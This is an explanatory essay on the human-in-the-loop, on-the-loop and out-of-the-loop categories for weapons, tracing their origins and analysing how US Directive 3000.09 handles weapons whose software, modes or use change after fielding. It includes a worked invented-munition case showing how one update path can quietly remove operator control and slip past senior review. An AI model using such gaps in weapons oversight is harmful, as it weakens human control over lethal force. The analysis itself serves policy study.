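# Human-in-the-loop categories for weapons, and whether they hold when a weapon changes after fielding

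## What do the three categories mean, and how can a weapon change after it is fielded?

Human-in-the-loop categories sort weapons by the part a person plays in an attack. The three in common use are human in the loop, human on the loop and human out of the loop. The "loop" is the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and carrying out the attack. Diplomats, lawyers and military officers use the terms mostly when they argue about autonomous weapons, which are, roughly, weapons that can pick and attack targets by themselves once someone switches them on.

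Officials usually decide a weapon's category before fielding, which is when a military makes the weapon available for operational use rather than tests and exercises. But a modern weapon runs on software that its makers may revise for decades. Crews also form habits, and commanders take the weapon to places its designers did not anticipate. A category that fit the weapon at approval may not fit it five years later, and some official duties depend on the category.

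### One test for all three

The three categories depend on who selects the target and who can stop the attack. If the weapon cannot attack a target until a person has chosen or approved that target, the human is in the loop. If the weapon can choose and attack targets itself while a person watches and can stop it, the human is on the loop. If it chooses and attacks targets with no person able, or expected, to intervene, the human is out of the loop. Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor, and Carolyn Sharp define the categories in nearly the same way in the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*. They also say that a person on the loop must observe the machine's decision and be able to intercede.

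The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has defended US Navy ships against incoming missiles since 1980, is a standard example of a weapon with a human on the loop. Aurel Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes how it searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and fires at threats, then checks whether the target was destroyed, with no operator input during the engagement. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), lists guns of this kind among the defensive systems whose users can cancel or suspend an attack.

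The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and then dives on a target, in this case a radar. According to Sari, it searches a predefined area for radar emissions, compares what it detects with a library of hostile signatures, and commits to attack on a match with no further human confirmation. By the test above, the human is out of the loop.

The categories can distinguish between weapons only if "the target" means a particular radar, vehicle or person. If choosing a kind of target counted as selecting the target, a person would be in the loop for nearly every weapon in existence. So a person who chooses the area and the kind of radar for a Harpy has not selected its target in this sense. Sari rightly points out that people still contribute to the selection, even when the weapon is truly autonomous. In NATO doctrine, target selection is a long process of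 narrowing down, from political guidance about permissible sets of targets, through intelligence work and legal validation, to a last positive identification before anyone fires. A weapon like the Harpy takes over only the end of that process.

### Which loop? The case of the AMRAAM

People still disagree about which category even familiar weapons belong in, often because they have different loops in mind. The usual example is the Advanced Medium-Range Air-to-Air Missile, or AMRAAM, which entered service in 1991. *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a teaching card for British defence project teams from King's Centre for Military Ethics, describes how one is fired. The pilot uses the aircraft's radar to find a "track", the radar trace of another aircraft, and establishes that it is hostile. The pilot then releases the missile, which flies to a predetermined volume of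 space, turns on its own radar, picks up the track and calculates an intercept.

The handover to the missile can be gradual. According to *Advanced Medium-Range Air-to-Air Missile (AMRAAM)*, a page from the US Navy's aviation command, NAVAIR, the launch aircraft sends target updates by data link during a long shot until the target comes within range of the missile's own radar. The missile then guides itself, as it can from the start at closer ranges. While it does so, the pilot may take evasive action, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AIM-120 AMRAAM* fact sheet.

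A human is in the loop for the decision to launch, but not for the last stretch of flight. The King's Centre concludes that whether a human is in the loop depends entirely on where one draws the loop. It also lists positions over, beside and after the loop, but these extra terms don't help unless the person using them says which loop they mean.

But an attack consists of many steps, and a machine can perform some of them and leave others to people. CNAS (2021), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists steps such as tracking and identifying possible targets, cueing them to operators, timing the shot and guiding the munition at the end of its flight. An article on the legal forum Just Security gives the example of a machine that could navigate a route with full autonomy while a person keeps full control over the destination. The phrase "out of the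 loop" also doesn't indicate how much is at stake, since, as the article notes, it applies to both a mine and a toaster once they are activated.

For weapons, "the loop" should consistently mean the choice of a particular target. By that standard, the AMRAAM is a human-in-the-loop weapon, because the pilot chose the target aircraft. This is compatible with the ICRC's view that autonomy in "locking on" to a pre-defined target does not by itself make something an autonomous weapon.

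The other half of the test is who can stop the attack. Once the missile is guiding itself, the pilot has little further role. With the StormBreaker, an American glide bomb, controllers can use a data link to send new target information in flight and to abort the mission after release, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs* (2026) reports. Both weapons get the same label when a person has picked the target, even though people have more control over the StormBreaker after release.

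Whether a missile selects its own target also depends on how the operator sets up the shot. Sari observes that someone who fires a missile that locks on after launch generally expects it to find the one target they intend to strike. If the operator widens the release parameters so that the seeker may choose any target of a given class within a search area, the missile begins to select targets itself, even with no change to its hardware.

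### Four sources of later change

A weapon can change after fielding in at least four ways. It can switch between built-in modes, people can update or retrain it, it can learn during use, or its setting or its operators' habits can change while the software stays the same. These changes differ mainly in who makes them and whether anybody would notice.

Many weapons are fielded with more than one mode. The ICRC notes that certain loitering munitions and close-in guns already in use either are autonomous weapons or have modes that function as autonomous weapons. A crew can therefore change such a weapon's category in seconds by switching modes. This is the most foreseeable kind of change because the designers built in the modes. Many mode changes don't alter the human's role, however. On every long shot, the AMRAAM switches from data-link guidance to its own radar, but the pilot's choice of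 target remains the same.

People also rewrite a weapon's software after it is fielded. Air Combat Command's *AIM-120 AMRAAM* (2022) lists the B, C and D versions of the missile as reprogrammable in the field. DOT&E's *AIM-120 Advanced Medium-Range Air-to-Air Missile (AMRAAM)*, from the Pentagon's operational test office, records that a new software load reached service in March 2024, with more planned for both the newest missiles and older ones. Testers had found problems, and after the fixes some early tests no longer represented the production missile. The evidence behind an approval can therefore become outdated before a weapon is fielded as well as after.

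An update of this sort can matter without changing the weapon's category. In September 2025 the manufacturer, Raytheon, disclosed that it had lengthened the AMRAAM's range "significantly", mostly through software. Jon Norman, a company vice president, said that pilots would need no extra training because the changes were transparent to them (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Raytheon Boosts AMRAAM’s Range ‘Significantly,’ Mostly with Software Changes*, 2025). The pilot still picks the aircraft, so the category holds. But the extra range came from longer flights, and a longer flight can put more time between the pilot's decision and the impact, which none of the three labels would reflect.

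Retraining is a special kind of update. In machine learning, a program acquires its behaviour from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. Before deployment, developers give the program many labelled examples, such as pictures of tanks and lorries. A training procedure measures the error in the program's guesses and slightly adjusts its internal settings, repeating this until the guesses are good enough. The developers then freeze the settings and install the result. A frozen program can still fail on unfamiliar input, but experience in the field does not alter it. If the developers later retrain it on new pictures, they produce a new version that someone has to install, and someone else has a chance to test it at that point.

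In situ learning, also called online learning, has no such point. The weapon's settings keep changing during use in response to what it encounters, so two munitions from the same crate may behave differently after a month. This need not change the person's role. For example, a weapon may become more accurate by learning how far ahead of a moving lorry to aim, while a person still chooses the lorry. The ICRC is concerned about weapons whose functioning can change after activation in ways that the user cannot understand, predict or explain. It argues that the resulting lack of control over their effects could make such weapons indiscriminate by nature, and so unlawful.

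A weapon can also stay the same while the conditions around it change. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that a targeting algorithm trained for one environment will produce confident but wrong outputs in another. It also argues that time pressure and automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output, turn supervision into rubber-stamping. Jensen and Sharp, who are much friendlier to autonomous weapons, similarly expect people to hesitate to override a system for fear that their own judgement is the faulty one, and to hesitate more as the system proves accurate. If they are right, a weapon's good record can itself change how people supervise it. Their claim about growing hesitation is a forecast, however, and only evidence can show how far it holds for real crews.

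### An invented munition

A hypothetical weapon helps distinguish these changes. Suppose an army buys a loitering munition to attack military vehicles. It circles for half an hour and sends video to an operator on the ground, and its software draws a box around every vehicle it classifies as military. The operator must choose each vehicle it attacks, and it keeps circling until they do. It also has an automatic mode for when jamming cuts the radio link, but the army keeps that mode locked. The army approves and fields the munition as a human-in-the-loop weapon.

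Each of these changes could happen on its own. A commander could unlock the automatic mode, so that the munition dives on any vehicle that matches a stored profile, without an operator choosing it. An update could replace the boxes with a single recommended target, so that the operator accepts or refuses one vehicle instead of choosing among several. The munition could learn in the field from operators' past picks and gradually stop boxing some kinds of vehicle, so that the operator unknowingly chooses from a shorter list. Even if the software stays the same, operators might start clicking within a second after seeing several hundred correct boxes, or the army might move from open desert to farmland, where operators must tell tractors from armoured vehicles themselves.

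Only the unlocked mode breaks the definition of human in the loop outright. In every other case a person still approves each target, so the munition would keep its category if judged by the wording alone. But the army approved a weapon whose operator looks over the vehicles in view and chooses one. Sari notes that automation in targeting can narrow an operator's decision to confirmation, and the recommended-target update has this effect.

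### The label and the actual part

The label is the category a weapon receives at approval. It is based on a particular configuration, an intended use and assumptions, often unstated, about how operators will behave. The human's actual part is what a person does in an attack, including what they see, how much time they have and what they can refuse. A category shift is a change after which the actual part differs from the one the approving officials assumed. A shift can increase or reduce the human's part. For example, a commander can order a crew to approve every shot from a gun that can fire by itself. Shifts can also be brief. The King's Centre points out that the level of human involvement can change during a single operation, which makes rigid classes less useful.

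When a weapon changes, whether its label still describes it and whether the duties attached to that label still apply are separate questions. US policy requires senior officials to give extra approval for certain autonomous weapons, and the parties to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, must review new weapons for lawfulness. If a commander unlocks the munition's automatic mode, the label immediately becomes wrong, but the duties that officials attached to it may stay the same until somebody reclassifies the weapon. An update to the warhead could leave the operator's choice unchanged and the label accurate, but still give the state reason to review the weapon's lawfulness again.

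## Where did the categories come from, and do any of them have legal force?

The loop terms come from engineers who wanted to divide work between an operator and a computer, Air Force planners who wanted to fly more drones with fewer crews, and campaigners who wanted a treaty to ban a kind of weapon. None of them was drafting a legal definition, and no treaty has adopted the terms. The US military has official classes for autonomous weapons, but it defines them in different terms, and its own officers have sometimes got this wrong.

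### Ten levels for an undersea robot

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reviewed how people can remotely control undersea vehicles that search for and recover objects. Sheridan and Verplank thought that nobody could yet build a robot to do this work alone, so they looked for arrangements between direct human control and full autonomy. Under what they called supervisory control, a person gives the machine a task and then monitors it. Their table of ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer became the best-known scale of automation.

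Most engineers know the scale from a shortened list. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) returns to the original, a three-page table with separate columns for the human's and the computer's actions, and arrows showing which steps depend on which. The shortened list keeps little except the computer's actions. The version below adds a last column giving the loop category for each level if the decision is which target to attack.

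| Level | What the computer does | Loop category |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | In the loop |
| 2 | Lists all the options | In the loop |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Recommends one option | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation once the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes it in the time allowed | On the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Out of the loop |
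| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Out of the loop |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if it determines that it should | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Acts and disregards the person | Out of the loop |

Half of the scale falls under "human in the loop", so a weapon can move far along it and keep that label. The invented munition described earlier at first draws a box around every vehicle it classifies as military, which is roughly level 2. The update that offers the operator a single target to accept or refuse moves it to level 5.

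Johnson and colleagues doubted that the numbers even run from less autonomy to more. When a computer fetches the options and a person chooses among them, it isn't obvious which has more power over the result if the computer can filter the options and the person has no other way to find out what they are. A munition that learns to stop drawing boxes around some kinds of vehicle raises this problem.

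They also noticed that level 6 gives the human plenty of time to stop the computer, yet the table has no "stop" function. A Phalanx crew can break off an engagement that has already begun, and no row covers that, so "on the loop" is not just a newer name for level 6.

Sheridan and his colleagues kept using the scale as a design aid. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offered a framework for choosing which functions to automate and how far. It separated acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting, so that one machine could be highly automated in some of these functions and less so in others.

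### The Air Force puts people "on the loop"

"On the loop" appears in the *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009), which set out how the service would develop its drones. The loop is the OODA loop, military shorthand for observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The planners expected that by 2047 computers would complete this cycle in microseconds or nanoseconds, too fast for a person to take part in each round. People would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring how the machine carried out certain decisions. Elsewhere, the plan equates "man on the loop" with supervisory control, the term Sheridan and Verplank had used for undersea robots.

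The plan dealt mainly with money, training and organisation. Colonel Eric Mathewson, whose office was responsible for it, said in the U.S. Air Force news release *Air Force leaders roll out UAS flight plan* (2009) that the service had to stop treating drones as a "separate, minor" capability. Moving people from "in" to "on" the loop was partly a way to save staff. One early proposal was to let a single pilot control several aircraft, which the planners thought could reduce the crews needed for transit flights by up to 40%. Later, one pilot would direct a swarm.

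The planners wrote that political and military leaders would have to resolve legal and ethical questions, including who would be responsible for mistakes, before anyone authorised a machine to make lethal decisions. If leaders did allow it, commanders would set the level of autonomy by type of mission, and sometimes by phase, much as they set rules of engagement for people. The humans monitoring the operation would be able to override the system or change its level of autonomy instantly during the mission.

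They also expected drones to change after fielding. In the last phase of the plan, from 2025 to 2047, people far from the battlefield could program new tactics into the aircraft at any time (a software update), or a drone could learn from the experience of others in its swarm (in situ learning). The U.S. Air Force's *RPA Vector* superseded the plan in February 2014.

### The Defense Science Board's case against levels

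By 2012 several parts of the US military had spent time and money on defining levels of autonomy. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the secretary of defense independent advice, argued that the military should stop defining them. The board believed that the Pentagon used too little autonomy and that talk of levels was one of the obstacles.

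The board's main objection to the levels was that a system can be at several of them at once, because some functions may need a person in the loop while the computer handles others. A drone might hold its course by itself while a person studies the video and decides whether to fire. The division of work also changes between phases of a mission. According to the board, developers who treated the levels as steps to move up concentrated on the machine and neglected the people working with it, which led to brittle designs that needed extra staff.

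The board blamed Sheridan's readers for this more than Sheridan himself. It said he had supplied a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were interacting at any given time during a mission, and that others wrongly took him to mean that a vehicle operates at a single level. Instead of using levels, the board wanted designers to examine who was using the system, how its tasks changed over a mission, and what trade-offs a design made, such as between adaptability and peak performance. The advice had some effect. Three years later, *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a briefing by the head of the Pentagon's autonomy research group, repeated the board's definition of autonomy and its proposed framework.

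This is persuasive as a criticism of design practice, but it is weaker against a category that rests on one function. Even if a drone has a dozen functions at a dozen levels of autonomy, an official can ignore the autopilot and ask whether a person chose the target, and that question can have a clear answer. The point about time is harder to answer, since a person may choose the target in one phase of a mission and not in the next.

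The board also insisted that no system is fully autonomous, because people supervise all of them to some degree. Taken literally, this would leave no weapons in the "out of the loop" category. The Harpy would count as supervised only if supervision includes launching a weapon and having no further control over what it hits.

The board also noted, with admiration, that troops had often used unmanned systems in ways that the engineers had not anticipated and the official requirements did not cover. It considered the ability to upgrade autonomy software without building new vehicles essential for the military. Both observations give a reason to doubt that a level chosen at the design stage would last after fielding.

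### A scheme for a campaign

On November 19, 2012, Human Rights Watch called on governments to ban fully autonomous weapons pre-emptively. *Losing Humanity* (2012), its report with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, made the case for the ban and brought the three loop terms together. Its definitions were close to the ones used here, but it described a weapon with the human out of the loop as one that can select targets and use force "without any human input or interaction".

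Human Rights Watch wrote that people "often" divided robotic weapons this way, and didn't claim to have invented the scheme. Its report put the scheme to public use. A commentary on the blog Duck of Minerva credited the report with sharpening a debate that had previously mixed up fully autonomous weapons with drones.

Human Rights Watch wanted to ban "fully autonomous weapons", and this aim affected which weapons it put in that category. It included any weapon with a human on the loop whose supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of it. It cited in support Major Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured autonomous weapons but agreed that an operator who merely rubber-stamped attacks would not provide effective oversight. So the mismatch between a weapon's label and the human's actual role was already an issue in 2012, and Human Rights Watch thought the actual role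 should decide the category. It is hard to say how limited is too limited, because the same operator may supervise well when little is happening but badly when twenty missiles arrive together.

The other end of the scheme also has a problem. Human Rights Watch wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist and described the automatic defences already in service as precursors. Yet *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary by Gregory C. Allen for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the Harpy as a decades-old drone whose manufacturer openly acknowledges that it is an autonomous weapon. Whether such a weapon is fully autonomous depends largely on whether launching it counts as "human input". The test used here considers only the choice of a particular target, and by that test fully autonomous weapons had existed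 for years.

Human Rights Watch has since described autonomous weapons systems without mentioning a loop. *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) describes them as systems that select and engage targets based on sensor processing instead of human inputs.

### One machine, one level

The early documents give little support to the idea, often assumed by people who use these schemes, that a machine has one level fixed by its designers. That assumption makes classification before fielding look sufficient, because a fixed level needs checking only once. Sheridan and Verplank's title for their table limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", so an engineer could apply it to each of a machine's decisions and get different levels. Sheridan and Verplank also distinguished between sharing control, when the human and the computer work on a task together, and trading control, when they pass it back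 and forth. According to the human-factors researcher de Winter, they were the first to address this choice. A machine that trades control with its operator has no single level, and neither does a drone like those the Air Force planned, whose commander could change its autonomy in mid-flight.

The assumption took hold as others simplified the table. Johnson and colleagues complained that researchers had stretched a description of one decision to cover all the activity of teams of people and machines. They quoted Sheridan, who was surprised that people had taken the levels so seriously. They also criticized the original work because supervisory control, as first conceived, was static. Its limits led other engineers to develop "adjustable autonomy" and similar methods, in which a system changes the division of work while it runs. Engineers were therefore questioning fixed levels before *Losing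 Humanity* appeared. Of the early schemes, Human Rights Watch's comes closest to the assumption because it sorts weapons rather than decisions. However, its exception for weak supervision depends on how people behave.

The assumption is most explicit in the rules for cars. Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, criticise the levels of driving automation published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. Under its standard, levels "are assigned, rather than measured", and they reflect the manufacturer's design intent. A car at Level 2 steers and controls its own speed while the driver supervises, and it stays at Level 2 even if the driver has stopped paying attention. Canellas and Haga point out that people are poor at monitoring machines for long periods, so a driver who is nominally in the loop ends up out of it in practice. Engineers use "out of the loop" in this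 way to describe a person who has lost track of what is happening, even if that person has full authority to intervene. In the weapons debate the phrase usually describes what the machine may do without a person, so a soldier can count as "on the loop" even after losing track of what is happening.

Sheridan again objected to how others had used his idea. Canellas and Haga quote him as saying in 2018 that levels of automation were never "a prescription for designing automation", and he gave the car levels as a key example of levels unsuited to their context.

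SAE's levels for cars also show how a descriptive scheme can gain legal weight. SAE says the levels impose no requirements, but the US road safety regulator adopted them as its standard categories, and when Canellas and Haga wrote, many states allowed cars up to Level 2 without formal regulation. A government could adopt the loop terms for weapons in the same way.

### Terms without a law behind them

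No treaty gives the loop categories legal force, so a government that promises a human in the loop and then fields a weapon without one does not breach a treaty merely by breaking that promise. Allen noted in 2022 that after eight years of talks at the United Nations, states had not even agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon. The existing law of war applies whatever a weapon is called. Whether or not a person approves each target, a party to Additional Protocol I must review a new weapon, and its forces must distinguish civilians from combatants when they use it. Lawyers can use the loop terms to describe what happened in an attack, but they need other rules to say whether it was lawful.

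In the United States, officials have often spoken as if a human in the loop were a requirement. CSIS gives two examples from 2021. In February Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on requirements for defences against drones, said Pentagon policy required a human within the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. In April General Mike Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, said a person had to be part of any decision to use lethal force against another human. He called this his own line and thought it was well within current policy. Breaking Defense, a news outlet, then reported the requirement as official policy.

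Allen replied that no such requirement existed, and that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy. Directive 3000.09, the 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, defined its own classes and required senior review for certain autonomous weapons. The Defense Science Board read it similarly in 2016. According to C4ISRNET (2016), the board stressed that the directive did not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons but required a much more rigorous review and approval process for them.

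The mistake can have practical effects. Allen observed that an officer responsible for counter-drone technology believed policy barred him from using autonomy in ways that it allowed and even exempted from senior review. For an official who believes this, the phrase works much like a ban, although nobody enacted one. This restraint is a poor safeguard, because it would disappear as soon as someone read the directive.

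### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The phrase has since appeared in official US doctrine, where it describes what the military may be leaving behind. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how US forces determine what to fire at. It did not announce the revision or release the text. Bloomberg News reviewed the document and disclosed the changes in June, in a story that NDTV also carried.

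A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions. It envisions systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says that the speed of future war and the progress of adversaries may require US forces to adopt "completely autonomous systems". But other passages warn against over-reliance on AI without human oversight, and hold commanders responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but does not provide them.

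When Bloomberg asked for comment, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official added that the department's AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets.

Both documents could be accurate, since the official was describing the present and the chapter is about the future. But "always" is a strong word to use two months after approving a doctrine that contemplates complete autonomy. Someone also has to decide which decisions count as "critical operational decisions." The claim about AI depends on how AI is defined, because the Phalanx can already select and fire at targets by itself. Allen observes that the US military almost always means machine learning when it calls a system "AI-enabled." If the official meant the same, a gun that runs on older kinds of software could select its own targets without making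 the statement false.

The doctrine's phrase "initiates actions" is also loose. It could mean that software opens fire while a person watches, which would put the human on the loop. It could also mean that software starts tracking a vehicle and proposes it as a target, and an officer then approves the strike. The human would then still be in the loop by the test used here, even though the software acted first.

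The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, not the doctrine or the press statement, determines which weapons need senior review. A presidential memorandum in June gave the department 90 days to update that policy.

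## How does US policy classify a weapon, and what happens when the weapon changes?

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, binds the armed services and the rest of the department. Ashton Carter signed the first version in November 2012, when he was deputy secretary of defense. Kathleen Hicks approved the latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), when she held the same post. It contains weapon classes, a requirement for senior review, and rules for weapons that change. On paper, the rules for changes go further than one might expect from a scheme of fixed labels, but most of them take effect only after somebody notices that a change matters.

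### Intended, designed and can

A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, "is intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon system designed so that operators can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

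The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) equates semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop, supervised weapons with a human on the loop, and full autonomy with a human out of the loop. The match is close but imperfect. Under the directive, supervised weapons are a kind of autonomous weapon, so a weapon with a human on the loop needs senior review unless an exemption covers it. The semi-autonomous class is also slightly wider than "in the loop", because an operator may select a particular formation of enemy tanks without choosing each tank. But the drafters do not count a model of tank as a specific target group, so someone who launches a Harpy at a type of radar has not selected a target under the directive either.

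The choice of verb matters once a weapon starts to change. "Can" describes what the machine is able to do, which testers can check on a range. "Designed" describes the developers' work, and "intended" describes what people plan to do with the weapon, which no experiment on the weapon itself can disprove. A semi-autonomous weapon that begins to behave differently may therefore keep its label, because its makers' intentions may not have changed.

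In a semi-autonomous weapon, the operator must keep control over the decision to select targets, but software may handle the other steps, from finding possible targets to steering the munition at the end of its flight. Developers could automate these steps one update at a time without changing the weapon's class. For example, the invented munition stays in the same class after its recommended-target update.

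Every weapon under the directive must also let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This phrase sets no fixed minimum for how much an operator does. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term, whose meaning can differ between weapons and even between functions of one weapon. An official objecting to the recommended-target update could cite the phrase, but could not point to a level that the update had crossed.

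The definitions can also overlap, because a weapon may be intended to attack only selected targets and still be able to attack others. Whether such a weapon needs senior review depends on intention, since the exemption covers semi-autonomous weapons without any mode in which they are "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". The invented munition's locked automatic mode is a borderline case, but the better reading is that the munition needed senior review from the start. The army bought the mode for use under jamming, and the review rule expressly covers weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. An army lawyer could still argue that nobody intends to use a mode that the army keeps locked.

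### What the seeker can see

Some guided missiles lock on to a target only after launch. The "acquisition basket" of such a missile is the space in which its seeker can detect a target when it turns on. The directive classes the missile as semi-autonomous if its users rely on tactics and procedures to maximise the probability that the basket contains only targets the operator has selected.

This clause is reasonable because without it, senior officials would have to review a large family of ordinary missiles whose users do choose a target before they fire. But it classifies a missile by how the crew fires it, even though the missile's chance of hitting the right target depends on what else is nearby.

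Suppose other vehicles of a matching type are scattered at random, with an average of *m* in each basket. The probability that a basket contains none of them is then e^(−*m*). The chosen vehicle is alone about 95% of the time in empty desert, with an average of 0.05, but only about 37% of the time on a busy front, with an average of 1. Better tactics could improve both figures, but "maximize" sets no minimum. A crew that does its best on the busy front meets the wording of the clause, even if the missile will often have other matching vehicles in its basket.

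### When a change needs senior review

Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. The first approval must come from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. Among other things, these officials check that realistic tests have taken place and that operators can understand the controls.

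A modification can make both approvals necessary again. If developers make a non-autonomous weapon autonomous, it needs senior review like any new autonomous weapon. If they modify an approved autonomous weapon, it needs a new review when its algorithms, its intended missions, environments or targets, or the expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from the approved ones by enough to take the weapon outside the scope of the earlier approval.

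This list is sensible, and it covers more than software changes. A weapon could need a new review because the army plans to use it in farmland instead of desert, even if its code hasn't changed. But the directive doesn't define "substantially", and the scope of an approval depends on how broadly officials wrote it. A programme office that expects many updates has an obvious reason to request a broad approval.

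Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt from senior review. So are supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they select only materiel (equipment, not people) as targets. A similar exemption covers supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, and another covers non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The table applies these rules to some possible changes.

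| Change after fielding | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| A semi-autonomous munition gets new recognition software, and operators still select every target | No |
| The same munition gets a mode for attacking vehicles that no operator has selected | Yes |
| A new algorithm takes an approved autonomous weapon outside the scope of its approval | Yes |
| A ship's supervised defensive gun gets a new algorithm for the same job | No |
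| A commander lets that gun select people as targets | Yes |
| Operators of a semi-autonomous munition stop examining its proposals | No |

As the fourth row shows, the list of substantial differences applies only to weapons that have already passed senior review. A gun like the Phalanx is exempt from that review when it defends a crewed ship against missiles. Its owners can therefore change how it picks targets without going to the under secretaries, though they still have to test the new version.

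Some weapons begin as systems that the policy does not cover. The directive excludes unarmed platforms, for example, so it assigns no class to a surveillance drone. If a unit later fits the drone with a guided warhead, the unit has created a weapon system that nobody classified when the drone entered service.

Combatant commanders, who run US operations in a region or a function such as special operations, must use weapons in line with their design, testing, operator training and approval. They must also ensure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon to operate outside the exemptions without specific approval. These duties apply in the field, where many changes happen, but a commander may receive a change as a routine software load, with no indication that it affects the weapon's class.

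Officials who rely on an exemption should document that decision before formal development and again before fielding. The directive doesn't set a later date for checking whether the decision is still correct. A working group of Pentagon officials can advise on whether a weapon needs senior review, but only when a service or another eligible part of the department asks.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review in cases of urgent military need, at the request of any of the three under secretaries or the vice chairman. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of each waiver.

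### Four states and one new path

The directive's rules on retesting use two engineering terms. An operating state is a variable, or a set of variables, that reflects the system's status. For example, a state could be described as "searching" or, in more detail, "searching with the radio link working". A state transition matrix shows which states the system can move between, and has *n* × *n* cells for *n* states.

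A simpler version of the invented munition has four states. It searches for vehicles, proposes an attack when it finds one that matches a stored profile, and attacks if the operator approves. In the fourth state, "attack unless vetoed", it dives unless the operator objects within ten seconds. The developers used this state in trials but removed every path into it before fielding. Nobody in the field can switch it on, as they could a locked mode, and the army fields the munition as a semi-autonomous weapon.

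The army then loses several munitions to enemy jamming while they are waiting for an answer. In response, the developers release an update that moves a munition to the fourth state if the radio link fails while it is proposing a target.

| Current state | Next: search | Next: propose | Next: attack on approval | Next: attack unless vetoed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | No match yet | Match found | Never | Never |
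| Propose | Operator refuses | No answer yet | Operator approves | **Never before the update; after it, when the link fails** |
| Attack on approval | Operator aborts | Never | Dive continues | Never |
| Attack unless vetoed | Operator vetoes | Never | Never | Countdown or dive continues |

The update changes one of sixteen cells. Matrix *A* has a 1 for each possible move and a 0 for each impossible one. In *A*², the cell in the "search" row and "attack unless vetoed" column gives the number of two-step routes between those states. Before the update, this cell is 0 in *A*² and every higher power of *A*, so a searching munition can never reach "attack unless vetoed". After the update, the cell is 1 in *A*² because the munition can move from "search" to "propose" and then to "attack unless vetoed".

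On this route the veto is nearly useless. The munition enters the fourth state only when the link has failed, so the operator cannot object unless the link recovers within ten seconds. If the munition receives no objection, it proceeds as if permission had been given.

The change should go through several checks. If the developers used an AI tool to write it, a Pentagon software instruction that took effect on September 8, 2026 applies. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, the instruction requires a human to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Reviewers must look for security holes, logical errors and safety implications. A careful reviewer might ask what happens to the veto when the radio fails, but even code without errors can change the weapon's class.

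Testers must then check that the new software has not degraded critical safety features, and identify any new operating states and "other relevant changes". This update adds only a path between states, because the fourth state was always in the software. Changes to the state transition matrix "may require" a new operational test of the whole weapon if the director of operational test and evaluation orders one. The veto still works when the radio is on, so testers will miss the problem unless they also try the veto with the link cut.

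Under US policy, the update makes the munition autonomous because it can now select and attack a vehicle without further intervention by an operator. None of the exemptions applies, since the munition isn't defending a base or a ship and no operator can stop it while the link is down. It therefore needs senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. The service must also arrange a separate legal review of the modification. Commanders may not use the new path until the approvals are in place.

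But the service has to submit the munition for senior review, and it will do so only if someone recognises that one new path in the update changes the munition's class. The programme office may see the update as a fix for a jamming problem. Senior review is therefore less certain to happen than testing, which has a fairly reliable trigger because each new version of the software gives testers something to examine.

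The label can also depend on whether the developers intended the change. If they open the path on purpose, the munition becomes an autonomous weapon. If a coding error opened the same path, the munition would behave identically, but the Pentagon would probably treat the result as a failure, which the directive defines to include software errors and degraded communications. The army would fix the error and keep the label.

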